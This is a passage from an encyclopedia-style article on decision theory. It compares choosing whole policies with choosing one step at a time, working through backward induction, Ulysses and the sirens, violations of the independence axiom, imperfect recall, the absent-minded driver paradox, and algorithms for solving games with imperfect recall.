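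Conditional choices also pose little difficulty for the strong thesis, because it doesn't rule out conditional credences. Suppose the cinema-goer has settled on the policy "take the bus if the radio reports that it is running, and otherwise read". She is 50% confident of a good report and sure that she will keep to her policy, so her credence that she will take the bus is 0.5. Levi has no reason to object, since she has finished choosing and is uncertain only about the radio report. He can give the same reply to one of Hájek's counterexamples, in which someone who can't decide between red and white tosses a fair coin and so has a credence of one half in each. She has already chosen to follow the coin, and is uncertain only about how it will land.

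While she is still choosing between policies, however, the same dispute arises about policies. Joyce and Hájek hold that she can have a credence that she will adopt each one. On their view, if Death predicts policies, they can be as unstable as acts, and we can ask whether a policy is ratifiable, even for an agent who will forget what she has seen. Levi holds that she can have no credence that she will adopt a policy she is still considering, or that she will perform any later act that depends on whether she adopts it. If she instead plans to decide again after the radio report, taking the bus is a later choice, and she can predict it now. Levi concludes that choosing a whole strategy at the start is not equivalent to choosing at each step, even when the possible acts and payoffs are the same.

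## Choosing one step at a time or a whole plan

The cinema-goer can decide in advance how she will respond to each possible radio report, or she can wait for the report and then choose an act. Usually she does the same thing either way, but this depends on several assumptions about her and her situation.

### Strategies and backward induction

Economists and game theorists usually call a policy a *strategy*. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses between two restaurants and then between pasta and fish. Her strategy includes a dish for each restaurant, even the one she doesn't intend to enter. This is useful because she can't tell whether a restaurant is worth entering without knowing what she would order there.

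Take a simpler case. The chance of rain is 0.4, and the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether it is going to rain or stay dry. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. If $o(s)$ is the forecast in state $s$, the expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_s Cr(s)\cdot U(\pi(o(s)), s).$$

There are four states. Rain with a wet forecast has a credence of 0.32, rain with a dry forecast 0.08, a dry day with a wet forecast 0.12, and a dry day with a dry forecast 0.48. With two forecasts and two acts, there are also four policies:

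| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 6 |
| Never take it | 0.6 · 10 = 6 |
| Take it only on a wet forecast | 0.44 · 6 + 0.48 · 10 = 7.44 |
| Take it only on a dry forecast | 0.56 · 6 + 0.12 · 10 = 4.56 |

The other method is *backward induction*, which starts from the last choice and works back to the first. After a wet forecast, her credence in rain is $0.32/0.44 \approx 0.73$. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 2.7 and taking it is worth 6, so she should take it. After a dry forecast, her credence in rain is $0.08/0.56 \approx 0.14$. Leaving the umbrella is then worth about 8.57, so she should leave it. Before the forecast, she can therefore expect $0.44\cdot 6 + 0.56\cdot 8.57 = 7.44$, which is the value of the best policy in the table.

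If she has to pay for the forecast, she can work back one more step to decide whether to buy it. Without it she gets 6 whatever she does, so it is worth buying at any price below 1.44. Working backwards also saves effort. Savage's shopper has 64 policies for buying grapes, but she can find the best one by comparing four amounts for each of three findings.

### Why the two methods agree

To see why the answers match, we can group the states by what she observes in them:

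$$EU(\pi) = \sum_o Cr(o)\,\Big[\sum_s Cr(s \mid o)\cdot U(\pi(o), s)\Big].$$

The bracket for each forecast depends only on the act she assigns to that forecast, so she can maximise each bracket separately. Each bracket is also what she would calculate after hearing that forecast. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if it is best judged before the agent observes anything. Here the ex ante optimal policy consists of the acts she would choose if she waited for the forecast.

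This argument uses four assumptions. Her values have to be stable, so that she applies the same $U$ later as she does now. She has to update by *conditioning*, so that her credence in each state after observing $o$ is her earlier $Cr(s \mid o)$. She has to remember what she observed, because someone who has forgotten the forecast can't treat the two cases differently. And the outcome must depend on her policy only through the acts she performs, so neither $Cr(s)$ nor $U$ can change with what she would have done after a different forecast.

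Suppose she knows that she won't update by conditioning. By her present credences, a wet forecast should leave her 73% confident of rain, but she knows it will leave her only 30% confident. She'll then leave the umbrella at home after either forecast, for an expected value of 6. She would now pay a friend up to 1.44 to put it in her bag if the forecast is wet. But if she pays, she is sure to do worse, by exactly the fee, than if she had taken the umbrella on a wet forecast herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Skyrms showed in 1993 that anyone who reasons backwards and plans to update other than by conditioning will make a choice of this kind in some specially contrived situation.

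The fourth assumption fails if a predictor responds to policies, but it can also fail because of the agent's own preferences. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea points out that game theorists usually identify consequences with the acts people actually perform, while a player may also care about what somebody *would* have done in circumstances that never arose. For example, someone who takes pride in being ready for rain benefits from her policy even when the forecast is dry.

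### Ulysses

In Homer's story, Ulysses has to sail past an island of sirens whose singing will make him want to stay for good. Before setting out, he would most like to hear them freely and then continue home to Ithaca. He can also have his crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. Suppose the first outcome is worth 10 to him, the second 7, and staying on the island 0.

The ex ante optimal policy is to sail untied and then continue home. A *naive* planner assumes that he can follow any path through the decision tree, so he adopts this policy, hears the song and never leaves the island. A *sophisticated* planner first predicts what he will choose at each later point and considers only the plans he would carry out. He sees that sailing untied leads to the island, so he has himself tied up, which is worth 7. A *resolute* planner would stick to the original plan, if that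 is possible. If Ulysses has credence $q$ that he would sail on, going untied is worth $10q$, and he should choose the ropes if $q$ is below 0.7.

In sophisticated planning, Ulysses uses backward induction, but he predicts his later choice from his later values and evaluates the result by his present ones. In the umbrella case, these values were the same. Some philosophers object that although his first choice is rational given what he expects, his choices over the whole voyage are not, because he would have done better by sailing freely and going home.

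According to abstracts collected in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, the economist Peter Hammond concluded in 1976 that both naive and sophisticated planners are likely to be incoherent when their tastes change, in the sense that no preference relation fits their choices. For example, the sophisticated Ulysses goes home tied up even though his decision tree includes going home free, but he would go home free if the sirens weren't on his route. The naive Ulysses ends up on the island, but he would choose the ropes if the island were the only alternative. No fixed ranking of the three outcomes produces either pattern.

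### Agents who violate independence

Plans and steps can also come apart when nobody's tastes change. The *independence axiom* requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Expected utility theory implies this axiom, but many people violate it in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which the agent holds one of a hundred tickets:

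| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| $L_2$ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| $L_3$ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| $L_4$ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

People tend to prefer $L_2$ to $L_1$ and $L_3$ to $L_4$. But the last column makes no difference within either pair, so

$$EU(L_1) - EU(L_2) = 0.01\,U(0) + 0.33\,U(2500) - 0.34\,U(2400) = EU(L_3) - EU(L_4),$$

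and no utilities for these sums of money fit both preferences.

Now suppose she learns whether her ticket is one of the first 34 before she has to choose. If it isn't, she gets $2,400 in one version of the game and nothing in the other. If it is, she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. Judged from the start, her best plan is to take the certain money in the first version, which amounts to $L_2$, and to gamble in the second, which amounts to $L_3$. But once she knows her ticket is among the first 34, she faces the same choice in both versions. Whichever option she then prefers, she will abandon her plan in one of the versions, unless she lets a prize she can no longer win affect her choice.

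She may meet all four of the earlier assumptions, but the equation still fails because she doesn't value a policy by adding up separate terms for each observation. If she would take the certain money, a sophisticated planner in her position would pay a small fee in the second version to commit herself to the gamble, or to avoid learning about her ticket until she has chosen. Lara Buchak defends such payments by distinguishing instrumental rationality from epistemic rationality.

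Hammond thinks the fault lies in her preferences. His "consequentialist" hypothesis, as he restates it, requires that in any finite decision tree, or any later part of one, the prospects an agent's behaviour leads to can be explained as a choice from the prospects available there, so the shape of the tree makes no difference. In 1988 he derived from this that the agent's preferences form an ordering and satisfy independence. If they are also continuous, she must maximise expected utility. For such an agent, it doesn't matter whether she chooses a plan at the outset or an act at each node (a point in the tree where she has a choice).

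The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld draws the opposite lesson, that without expected utility, choosing at the outset and choosing at each node are different problems, so a theory of choice shouldn't have to treat them alike. According to the *Editors' Note* to an exchange about his work, Seidenfeld would rather give up ordering than independence, because giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence over time that Levi's theory avoids. On Levi's rule, an agent may have several probability and utility functions at once, and an option is admissible only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one pairing of a probability function with a utility function.

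For example, a woman hasn't settled how to weigh salary against free time. Job A scores 5 on one weighting and 3 on the other, while job B scores 3 and 5. Today she can also accept job A with a bonus, which scores 6 and 4. If she chooses a plan today, taking A without the bonus is inadmissible, because A with the bonus scores higher on both weightings. But if she turns down the bonus today, A and B are both admissible tomorrow, so she may take A. The two methods therefore differ for her as well, and by Hammond's standard she is as irrational as the woman with the ticket.

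Seidenfeld applies a narrower test, which Rabinowicz (1995) explains. Under *dynamic substitution*, a plan stays acceptable if we replace an option at one node with another that is equally good. Suppose the woman with the ticket would, at the time of choosing, find $2,300 for certain as good as the gamble. At the outset, she prefers $L_3$ to a 34% chance of $2,400, and therefore also to a 34% chance of $2,300. She fails the test because replacing the gamble with $2,300 makes her plan worse now, even though she would be indifferent between the two when choosing. The job seeker passes because she isn't indifferent between A and B. If she were, adding a small bonus to either one would make her prefer it. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld likewise find that, in problems with several steps, independence is needed to prevent a form of Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

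Steele (2010) observes in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* that Seidenfeld's argument depends on later choices between options the agent is indifferent about. This seems generous to the job seeker, who may turn down A with a bonus and then accept A without one. Her best defence is that nothing forces her to do so. Gustafsson describes the usual argument for independence, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, as showing that people who violate it would in some situation *have* to act against their own preferences. The job seeker, by contrast, can always take A with the bonus today or B tomorrow.

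### Trusting one's later judgment

Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* sets out to explain when an agent should trust her present judgment over her later one, as Ulysses does, and when she should trust her later judgment, as the woman with the umbrella does because she will have heard the forecast by then. On the usual definition, a strategy makes acts depend on external events. Since an agent can respond only to events she finds out about, Spohn instead makes acts depend on her future *decision situation*, her beliefs and desires at the time. Observation can change these, and so can forgetting, education, boredom and drugs.

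In Spohn's main example, friends in the country have invited him to dinner, and he expects to get drunk. He can take a cab both ways, or drive there and decide later how to get home.

| Plan | Value judged sober | Value judged drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Cab both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, cab home | −30 | −30 |
| Drive both ways | −50 | −5 |

At the end of the evening, he will think the risk of an accident is as low as ever and drive home. If he relied on that judgment now, he would take his car. While sober, he thinks the best plan is to drive there and take a cab home, but he knows he won't keep to it. Of the plans he would carry out, his sober judgment is that taking a cab both ways is better, so he should order the cab.

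In Spohn's theory, a future situation determines what the agent will do in it, but not always how she should evaluate that behaviour now. For the evaluation she uses its *positive counterpart*, the standpoint she would have reached through all the favourable changes open to her and none of the unfavourable ones. Suppose act $a$ leads to situation $i$ with probability $p_i$. If $s_i$ is the strategy that will look best to her there, and $i^+$ is the positive counterpart, the value of the act is

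$$V(a) = \sum_i p_i \cdot EU_{i^+}(s_i).$$

After hearing a forecast, the agent is already at the better standpoint, so $i^+$ is $i$. After she has spent an evening drinking wine, $i^+$ is her sober standpoint. When a favourable change could have turned out in several ways, as with an observation she decides not to make, Spohn averages over those ways.

To apply this, the agent has to rank her possible future standpoints as superior, inferior or incomparable. Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle* provides a partial test for beliefs. It implies that an agent's credence now should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, weighted by how likely she is to have them. The forecast satisfies the principle, since $0.44\cdot\tfrac{8}{11} + 0.56\cdot\tfrac17 = 0.4$. The dinner guest violates it, because he now thinks the risk of driving is high but is certain he will later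 think it is low. Spohn considers the principle necessary for a favourable change but not sufficient, since a bad change might satisfy it by accident.

Desires have no such test. Spohn mentions some considerations, such as whether the agent brought about the change herself or someone else forced it on her, but treats the ranking as her subjective assessment. So Ulysses can't use the theory to find out whether the sirens' song would corrupt or enlighten him. He has to decide that before the theory can recommend an action.

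Incomparable standpoints raise a harder problem. Spohn hated beer until he was 35 and then learned to like it, and many people would call such a change neither good nor bad. If an agent can choose whether to undergo such a change, Spohn recommends evaluating each future by its own standards and choosing the one with the higher expected utility. But the two expected utilities come from different utility functions. Preferences fix a utility function only up to a choice of zero point and unit, so we can't compare the two without a way to put them on a common scale.

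The full theory is also very demanding. An agent who faces four successive choices, with only two possible situations after each, may have to consider 56 nested situations. Spohn doubts that anyone has ever thought about a decision this way.

### Plans of different scope

Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that agents should choose plans rather than single acts, and that it makes no sense to look for the best plan.

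For the first claim, Pollock imagines an agent who has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Suppose each load is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once does an expected 5 worth of damage to the springs. Moving only the gold or only the silver is worth 9. Moving both in one trip is worth 14, so it is the best single act, but making two trips is worth 18. Pollock concludes that moving the gold by itself is rational only as part of the plan to make two trips.

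Backward induction gives the same answer without selecting a plan. If the agent moves the gold first, its best next step is to fetch the silver, which adds another 9. Moving the gold first is therefore worth 18, and an agent that expects to make the second trip can choose it as a single act. The example shows that the agent has to choose a plan only if we ignore what the agent will do next. Pollock ignored this in his 2003 paper, where he stipulated that the expected value of an act is the value of performing it and *none* of the alternatives.

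The second claim concerns plans of different lengths. The obvious rule, adopting a plan only if no competing plan has a higher expected value, would almost never let an agent adopt one, because almost every plan has a better competitor. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 10, delivering it to office 2 is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. The plan "deliver to office 2, then recharge" is worth 13, which is more than delivering to office 1 alone. "Deliver to office 1, then recharge" is worth 15, and the robot can raise the value further by adding more errands.

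This looks like a problem with comparing plans that cover different things. If every plan must cover both the delivery and the battery, delivering to office 1 and recharging is the best. Pollock replies that the best plan for a larger problem may not contain the best plan for a smaller one. This is true when errands interact, for example if there is a cheap charger next to office 2. But it shows only that a plan can be the best of its limited scope and still turn out to be a mistake.

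Only *universal* plans, which cover the rest of the agent's existence, avoid the problem of scope altogether. Pollock grants that comparing these by expected value is plausible at first, but he objects that nobody could construct one. An agent that distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have to plan for $2^{300}$ situations, about $10^{90}$, which is more than his estimate of the number of particles in the universe. The number of situations makes the best plan impossible to find, but does not make it undefined. There might also be no best plan, if the agent could keep improving its plans forever.

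People can sometimes find the best policy even when the number of policies is huge, as another of Pollock's examples shows. There are 300 blocks on a table, and each is greasy with probability 0.5. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The agent earns $100 for each block removed. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only 10% of the time with a greasy one. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. The problem has more than $10^{743}$ possible states of belief, yet everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that they should push each button once and never look. The first push of a button is worth $0.55\cdot 100 - 2 = 53$ dollars. If a block is still there after a push, it must be greasy, so a second push is worth only $0.1\cdot 100 - 2 = 8$ dollars. With 300 chances and 300 blocks, any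 second push would take the place of a more valuable first push.

Pollock's own proposal is that an agent should keep improving its *master plan*, the combination of all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. If $M$ is the master plan and $M\Delta C$ is the result of making a change $C$ to it, the change is rational exactly when

$$EV(M\Delta C) > EV(M).$$

A change may delete old plans as well as add new ones. If the robot thinks of office 2 first, it may plan to deliver there, then switch to office 1 when it notices that this is better. When the time comes to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far and doesn't need to have reached a final one.

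This is sensible advice for an agent with limited time, but the agent still has to choose step by step. A master plan leaves out most of what the agent will do, so the agent has to predict its later choices to work out the plan's expected value. A plan to go for a walk that doesn't mention an umbrella is worth 7.44 to someone who will check the forecast and act on it, and 6 to someone who won't. The sophisticated Ulysses also had to predict his own later choices.

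Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) discusses "enlivened" decision trees, which grow over time in ways that no one can model accurately in full detail. An agent in such a tree can't list all its policies at the outset. It also can't work backwards from the last choice, because it doesn't yet know what that choice will be.

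## Decision points the agent cannot tell apart

Planning ahead gives the cinema-goer the same result as waiting for the radio report only if she remembers the report when she has to act. An agent who forgets may face several decision points that she cannot tell apart, and any policy she can follow has to treat them alike.

Game theorists call a group of decision points that the agent can't tell apart an *information set*. She has *perfect recall* if she always knows which information sets she has already been through and what she did at each. Suppose someone hides a spare key in the shed or the garage in the morning and by evening forgets which she chose. She lacks perfect recall, because the two possible evenings belong to one information set. She still knows that it is evening and that she has hidden the key. A more severe condition is *absentmindedness*, a term from Piccione and Rubinstein's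 *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). An absentminded agent can pass through the same information set twice, so she may not know whether she has already made the choice in front of her.

An agent can fail to tell decision points apart without losing any memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a motorist who has a perfect mental picture of every junction but can't work out that this is the 17th. In 1957 J. R. Isbell had in mind an organisation whose members have the same interests and act at different times on simple instructions. In that case, the policy is the set of instructions.

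### Randomising once or every time

An agent can draw a complete policy at random before she starts and then follow it. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*. In a *behavioural strategy*, she instead randomises afresh each time she acts, using fixed probabilities for each information set.

Kuhn's theorem (1953) implies that the difference between mixed and behavioural strategies doesn't matter if she has perfect recall. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that leads to each possible ending with the same probability, and vice versa. To convert a mixed strategy, we take each information set and keep only the policies that fit what she has done so far. The probability of an act there is the combined chance of the remaining policies that prescribe it, divided by the combined chance of all the remaining policies. She can use these probabilities only if she remembers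 what she has done.

Suppose the person with the key tosses a coin to choose between "hide it in the shed and look there" and "hide it in the garage and look there". With this mixed strategy she always finds the key, but to follow it she must remember the toss, which would also tell her where the key is. If she instead uses a behavioural strategy, randomising separately in the morning and the evening with even chances of each hiding place, she finds the key only half the time. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, therefore treat behavioural strategies as the natural ones for forgetful agents, since mixed strategies require memory that these agents lack.

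A mixed strategy is never worth more than the best policy in the draw, because its value is an average of those policies' values. A behavioural strategy can be worth more than every policy without randomisation, but Isbell showed that this requires absentmindedness. If the agent passes through each information set at most once, her expected utility is a linear function of any one probability, with the others held fixed, so it is greatest when that probability is 0 or 1. If she may pass through the same set twice, the probability can be multiplied by itself. Her expected utility may then be nonlinear and greatest at a probability between 0 and 1.

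### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, someone in a bar is planning her drive home. Exiting the highway at the first junction takes her to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second exit leads home, worth 4. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and she won't remember whether she has already passed one.

She is able to exit at either junction, so Pollock's doubts about ability don't apply. But she can't follow the policy "exit only at the second junction". Without randomising, she can either always exit, which is worth 0, or always continue, which is worth 1. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between these is worth less than 1.

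Now let her randomise at each junction, continuing with probability $p$. She gets home if she continues once and then exits, so

$$EU(p) = (1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2\cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope, $4-6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, where the policy is worth $4/3$. She then gets home on two trips in nine, reaches the motel on four, and ends up in the disastrous area on three.

A decision theory that can select only a deterministic act therefore does worse here than one that can select a randomised policy. In Damascus, a coin helped because Death could predict the woman's choice but not how the coin would land. The driver faces no predictor or opponent. Randomising helps her because it lets her act differently at two places where she has the same information.

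Suppose a driver who can't randomise plans in the bar always to continue. She will pass both junctions, so when she reaches one, she thinks it equally likely to be either. Exiting is then worth $0.5\cdot 0 + 0.5\cdot 4 = 2$, while continuing leads to the motel, worth 1. She now wants to exit, although her preferences haven't changed and she knew in the bar that she would come to a junction. But if she then reflects that the same reasoning would have made her exit at the first junction, she will conclude that she is at the first junction now and should continue after all.

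Randomising doesn't make the puzzle go away. On the best policy, she reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so her credence that she is at the first is $1/(1+\tfrac23) = 3/5$. Suppose she can choose a new probability $r$ of continuing, for this junction and any later one. Its value is

$$\tfrac35\,(4r-3r^2) + \tfrac25\,(4-3r),$$

which is greatest at $r = 1/3$, where it is 1.8. Keeping to $2/3$ gives only 1.6. But if $1/3$ had been her policy all along, her credence in being at the first junction would be $3/4$, and the same reasoning would recommend $1/2$. Only $4/9$ recommends itself, and judged from the bar it is worth about 1.19, less than the original plan.

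### Choosing for the present junction only

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the considerations differ between the bar and the road but deny that there is any paradox. Their main point, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in a reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), is that a driver at one junction "can determine the action only there". She should hold her behaviour at the other junction fixed and compare the two acts available now. If her policy is $p = 2/3$, then

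$$\text{exit: } \tfrac35\cdot 0 + \tfrac25\cdot 4 = \tfrac85, \qquad \text{continue: } \tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\cdot 4 + \tfrac23\cdot 1\right) + \tfrac25\cdot 1 = \tfrac85.$$

She is indifferent, so she has no reason to abandon the policy. A policy is *planning-optimal* if it is best when judged from the bar, and *action-optimal* if no single act at a decision point improves on it while everything else stays fixed. Action-optimality is therefore a form of ratifiability.

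The policy of always continuing fails the test, since exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If the driver can randomise, this is not a problem, because always continuing wasn't her best policy in the bar either. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that she may be unable to randomise, and they think the puzzle is strongest in that case. They have a point, because always exiting fails too. A driver who will exit at the next junction should continue past this one to get home. So a driver who can't randomise has no action-optimal policy.

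For drivers who can, the agreement between bar and road is not a coincidence. If she is at the first junction, continuing gains her $4-3p$ compared with exiting, and at the second it loses her 3. Her credences in being at the two junctions are $1/(1+p)$ and $p/(1+p)$, so the expected gain from continuing is

$$\frac{(4-3p) - 3p}{1+p} = \frac{4-6p}{1+p}.$$

The numerator is the slope of $EU(p)$. A small change in the policy affects what she does at both junctions, and its total effect is the sum of the effects at each, weighted by how likely she is to reach it. On the road, her credences give the junctions the same relative weights. So if one act now would improve on the policy, a small shift of the policy towards that act would have had higher expected utility when she was planning at the bar. No shift can improve the best policy, so no single act can either. Piccione and Rubinstein prove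 that this holds for every optimal behavioural strategy.

Piccione and Rubinstein still don't accept that the driver has to treat her choice at the other junction as fixed. She knows that the next junction will look the same and that she will reason the same way there, so they find it odd for her to assume that she will change her mind only once. Some agents can also influence their later conduct even though they will forget their reasons. Piccione and Rubinstein compare such an agent to an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them whether to fire. The list of junctions and payoffs therefore doesn't determine how much the driver controls. But Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves called keeping to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and treating the other choice as fixed lets her keep to it.

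### Credence about where one is

The agreement also depends on the credence of $3/5$. The general rule is

$$Cr(h \mid I) = \frac{\Pr(h)}{\sum_{h'\in I}\Pr(h')},$$

where $I$ is the information set the agent finds herself in, and $\Pr(h)$ is the probability of reaching decision point $h$ under her policy. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, call this *generalised thirding*. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Thirders say that on waking her credence in heads should be 1/3, because a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. Halvers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin.

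Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a halver-style rule for the driver, which divides the probability of each whole trip equally among the junctions on that trip. At $p = 2/3$, her credence in being at the first junction is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac23$. Exiting is then worth $4/3$ and continuing $5/3$, so she would abandon the best policy.

Halving can also cost an agent money. Suppose a fair coin sends a traveller past one checkpoint or past two, and she can't tell the checkpoints apart. At each checkpoint, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if she is on the short route and loses $1 otherwise. If she halves, her credence in the short route is 1/2 at every checkpoint, so she always accepts. She gains $1.10 on half her trips and loses $2 on the other half, for an average loss of 45 cents per trip.

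Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that thirding has a strange consequence of its own. The driver values her policy at $4/3$ in the bar and at $8/5$ when she reaches a junction, even though she was certain from the start that she would reach one. Before leaving, she would consider $4/3$ a fair offer to call off the trip, but at a junction she would refuse it.

A related case in Aumann and colleagues' *The Forgetful Passenger* suggests that the shift is harmless. A lottery ticket costs $30. Half of the trips have one stop and half have two, and every ticket pays $100 on half of the longer trips. A ticket bought before departure wins a quarter of the time and loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys one at every stop gains $5 on average, since she always holds two tickets when she wins. At any stop, thirding gives her a credence of 1/3 that she is on a winning trip, which makes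 the ticket worth buying. Buying at every stop is also a good policy when judged from the start.

Holding the other junction fixed is causal reasoning, because the driver's act here doesn't cause her act there. An evidential decision theorist would treat the present choice as a sign of what she does at both junctions. Combined with thirding, this reasoning gives the inferior $4/9$. Tewolde and colleagues instead pair EDT with a rule called generalised double halving and get $2/3$. So neither CDT nor EDT gives the driver a recommendation without a rule for her credence about where she is. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends thirding to agents whose choices others predict.

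### Policies that pass without being best

A slope of zero can mark a lower peak, or even the bottom of a valley, so the causal test also lets through some bad policies. Suppose a patient has to take one of two medicines in the morning and again in the evening, and can never remember whether she has had the first dose. Two doses of medicine A are worth 2, two doses of B are worth 3, and one of each is worth 0. If she takes A with probability $x$, her policy is worth

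$$2x^2 + 3(1-x)^2.$$

Always taking B is best, with a payoff of 3. But always taking A is also action-optimal, because if her other dose is A, switching to B now would reduce her payoff from 2 to 0. Taking A with probability $x = 0.6$ is action-optimal too, because either medicine then has an expected payoff of 1.2 and she is indifferent between them, even though this value of $x$ gives her the lowest expected payoff.

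The evidential test excludes both of these, because she would assume that changing this dose also changes the other one. The test doesn't help the person with the key. Suppose finding the key is worth 3 if it is in the garage and 2 if it is in the shed, where it gets damp. Hiding it in the shed and looking there passes both tests, since she won't find it if she changes only her morning choice or only her evening choice. The morning and the evening are different information sets, so even an evidential reasoner holds one choice fixed while considering the other.

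*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) shows that every optimal policy passes the evidential test, and every policy that passes the evidential test passes the causal one, but neither statement is true in reverse. Without absentmindedness, the two tests agree. If there is only one information set, as for the driver and the patient, only optimal policies pass the evidential test.

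An agent who only checks her acts one at a time can therefore stay with a poor policy indefinitely. To avoid this, she has to compare whole policies before she starts. Aumann and colleagues think this is also when an absent-minded agent can coordinate her choices.

### Computing the policies

That comparison can be very hard. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the decision tree. Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that without perfect recall, deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, even with just one information set and at most three moves on any path. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case. Policies that pass the causal test are easier to approximate, because standard gradient ascent methods lead to them.

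Zheng and colleagues look for the best policy by a method that also proves it is the best. The driver's problem shows the idea:

$$\tfrac43 - (4p - 3p^2) = 3\left(p-\tfrac23\right)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so no policy can be worth more than $4/3$. For larger problems, a computer searches for a similar proof built from sums of squares. Each level of the search allows more complicated expressions and gives an upper bound at least as tight as the previous one. The bounds converge on the best value, and for almost all problems they reach it after finitely many levels. Without absentmindedness, the level needed depends on the number of information sets. Some well-behaved problems, including the driver's, need only the first level.

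In *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025), Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan convert problems without absentmindedness into problems where the agent forgets only her own past acts, and so identify new classes of problems solvable in polynomial time. According to Zheng and colleagues, the converted problem can be exponentially larger than the original.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several methods on 61 problems with trees of up to about 23 million nodes. In some problems, an agent can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use. In others, it searches for suitable candidates but has to forget the unsuitable ones for privacy. The remaining problems are random. The commercial solver Gurobi, which looks for the best policy overall, finished on only 17 problems. Gradient descent, which improves a policy in small steps, reached one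 that very nearly passes the causal test on 44.

A variant of *regret matching* did so on 55. At each information set, regret matching keeps a running total for every act of how much better that act would have done than the current mixture. It then sets the probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. A selection of the results shows the differences in value and time:

| Problem | Gurobi | Gradient descent | Regret matching variant |
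|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, 3,000 nodes | 6.25 in 1 min | 6.25 in 0.3 s | 6.25 in 0.3 s |
| Testing, 540,000 nodes | 6.41, unfinished | 8.54 in 48 s | 8.54 in 19 s |
| Random, 42,000 nodes | 0.69, unfinished | 0.55, unfinished | 0.65 in 6 min |
| Search, 2.2 million nodes | no result | 16.20, unfinished | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Random, 23 million nodes | no result | 0.94 in 3 h 37 min | 0.96 in 23 min |

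The optimiser AMSGrad converged on 60 problems, more than any other method, but the researchers had tried 27 settings for it and reported the best, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune. In the examples they list where Gurobi finished, the faster methods had also found an optimal policy. That is encouraging, but we can infer little from it about the large problems, where nobody knows the best value. In the random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had already found a better policy than regret matching did. The researchers also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the best.

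Working out how much an agent loses by forgetting is harder still. With perfect recall, the driver would always get home and receive 4, three times what her best policy gives her without it. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study how large this ratio can get for a given tree and pattern of forgetting if the payoffs can be anything. Even without absentmindedness, deciding whether that maximum exceeds a given threshold belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

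Like Savage's shopper with extra information, an agent acting alone never does worse for remembering, provided she chooses the best policy. But she can do worse when other people respond to what she can remember. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) applies Aumann, Hart and Perry's approach to a negotiator who can't tell whether the deadline has arrived. In equilibrium, he acts as if he had committed in advance to one randomised rule for every round. He can credibly reject a poor offer in the last round, since for all he knows there is time for a better one, so the other side may make concessions. If he could keep track of the rounds, he would accept whatever he was offered at the end, and the other side would have no reason to concede anything.

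## When the outcome depends on the policy itself

The negotiator who couldn't keep track of the rounds did well because the other side responded to what he would do. People often respond to what someone would do in a situation that never arises. A bank may refuse a loan to someone who would default if she lost her job, even if she would have kept the job.

Responses like this break the link between planning ahead and choosing one step at a time. The woman with the umbrella could find the best act for each forecast separately, because her policy affected the outcome only through the act she performed. If other people respond to the policy itself, its value is

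$$EU(\pi) = \sum_s Cr(s)\cdot U(\pi(o(s)), s, \pi).$$

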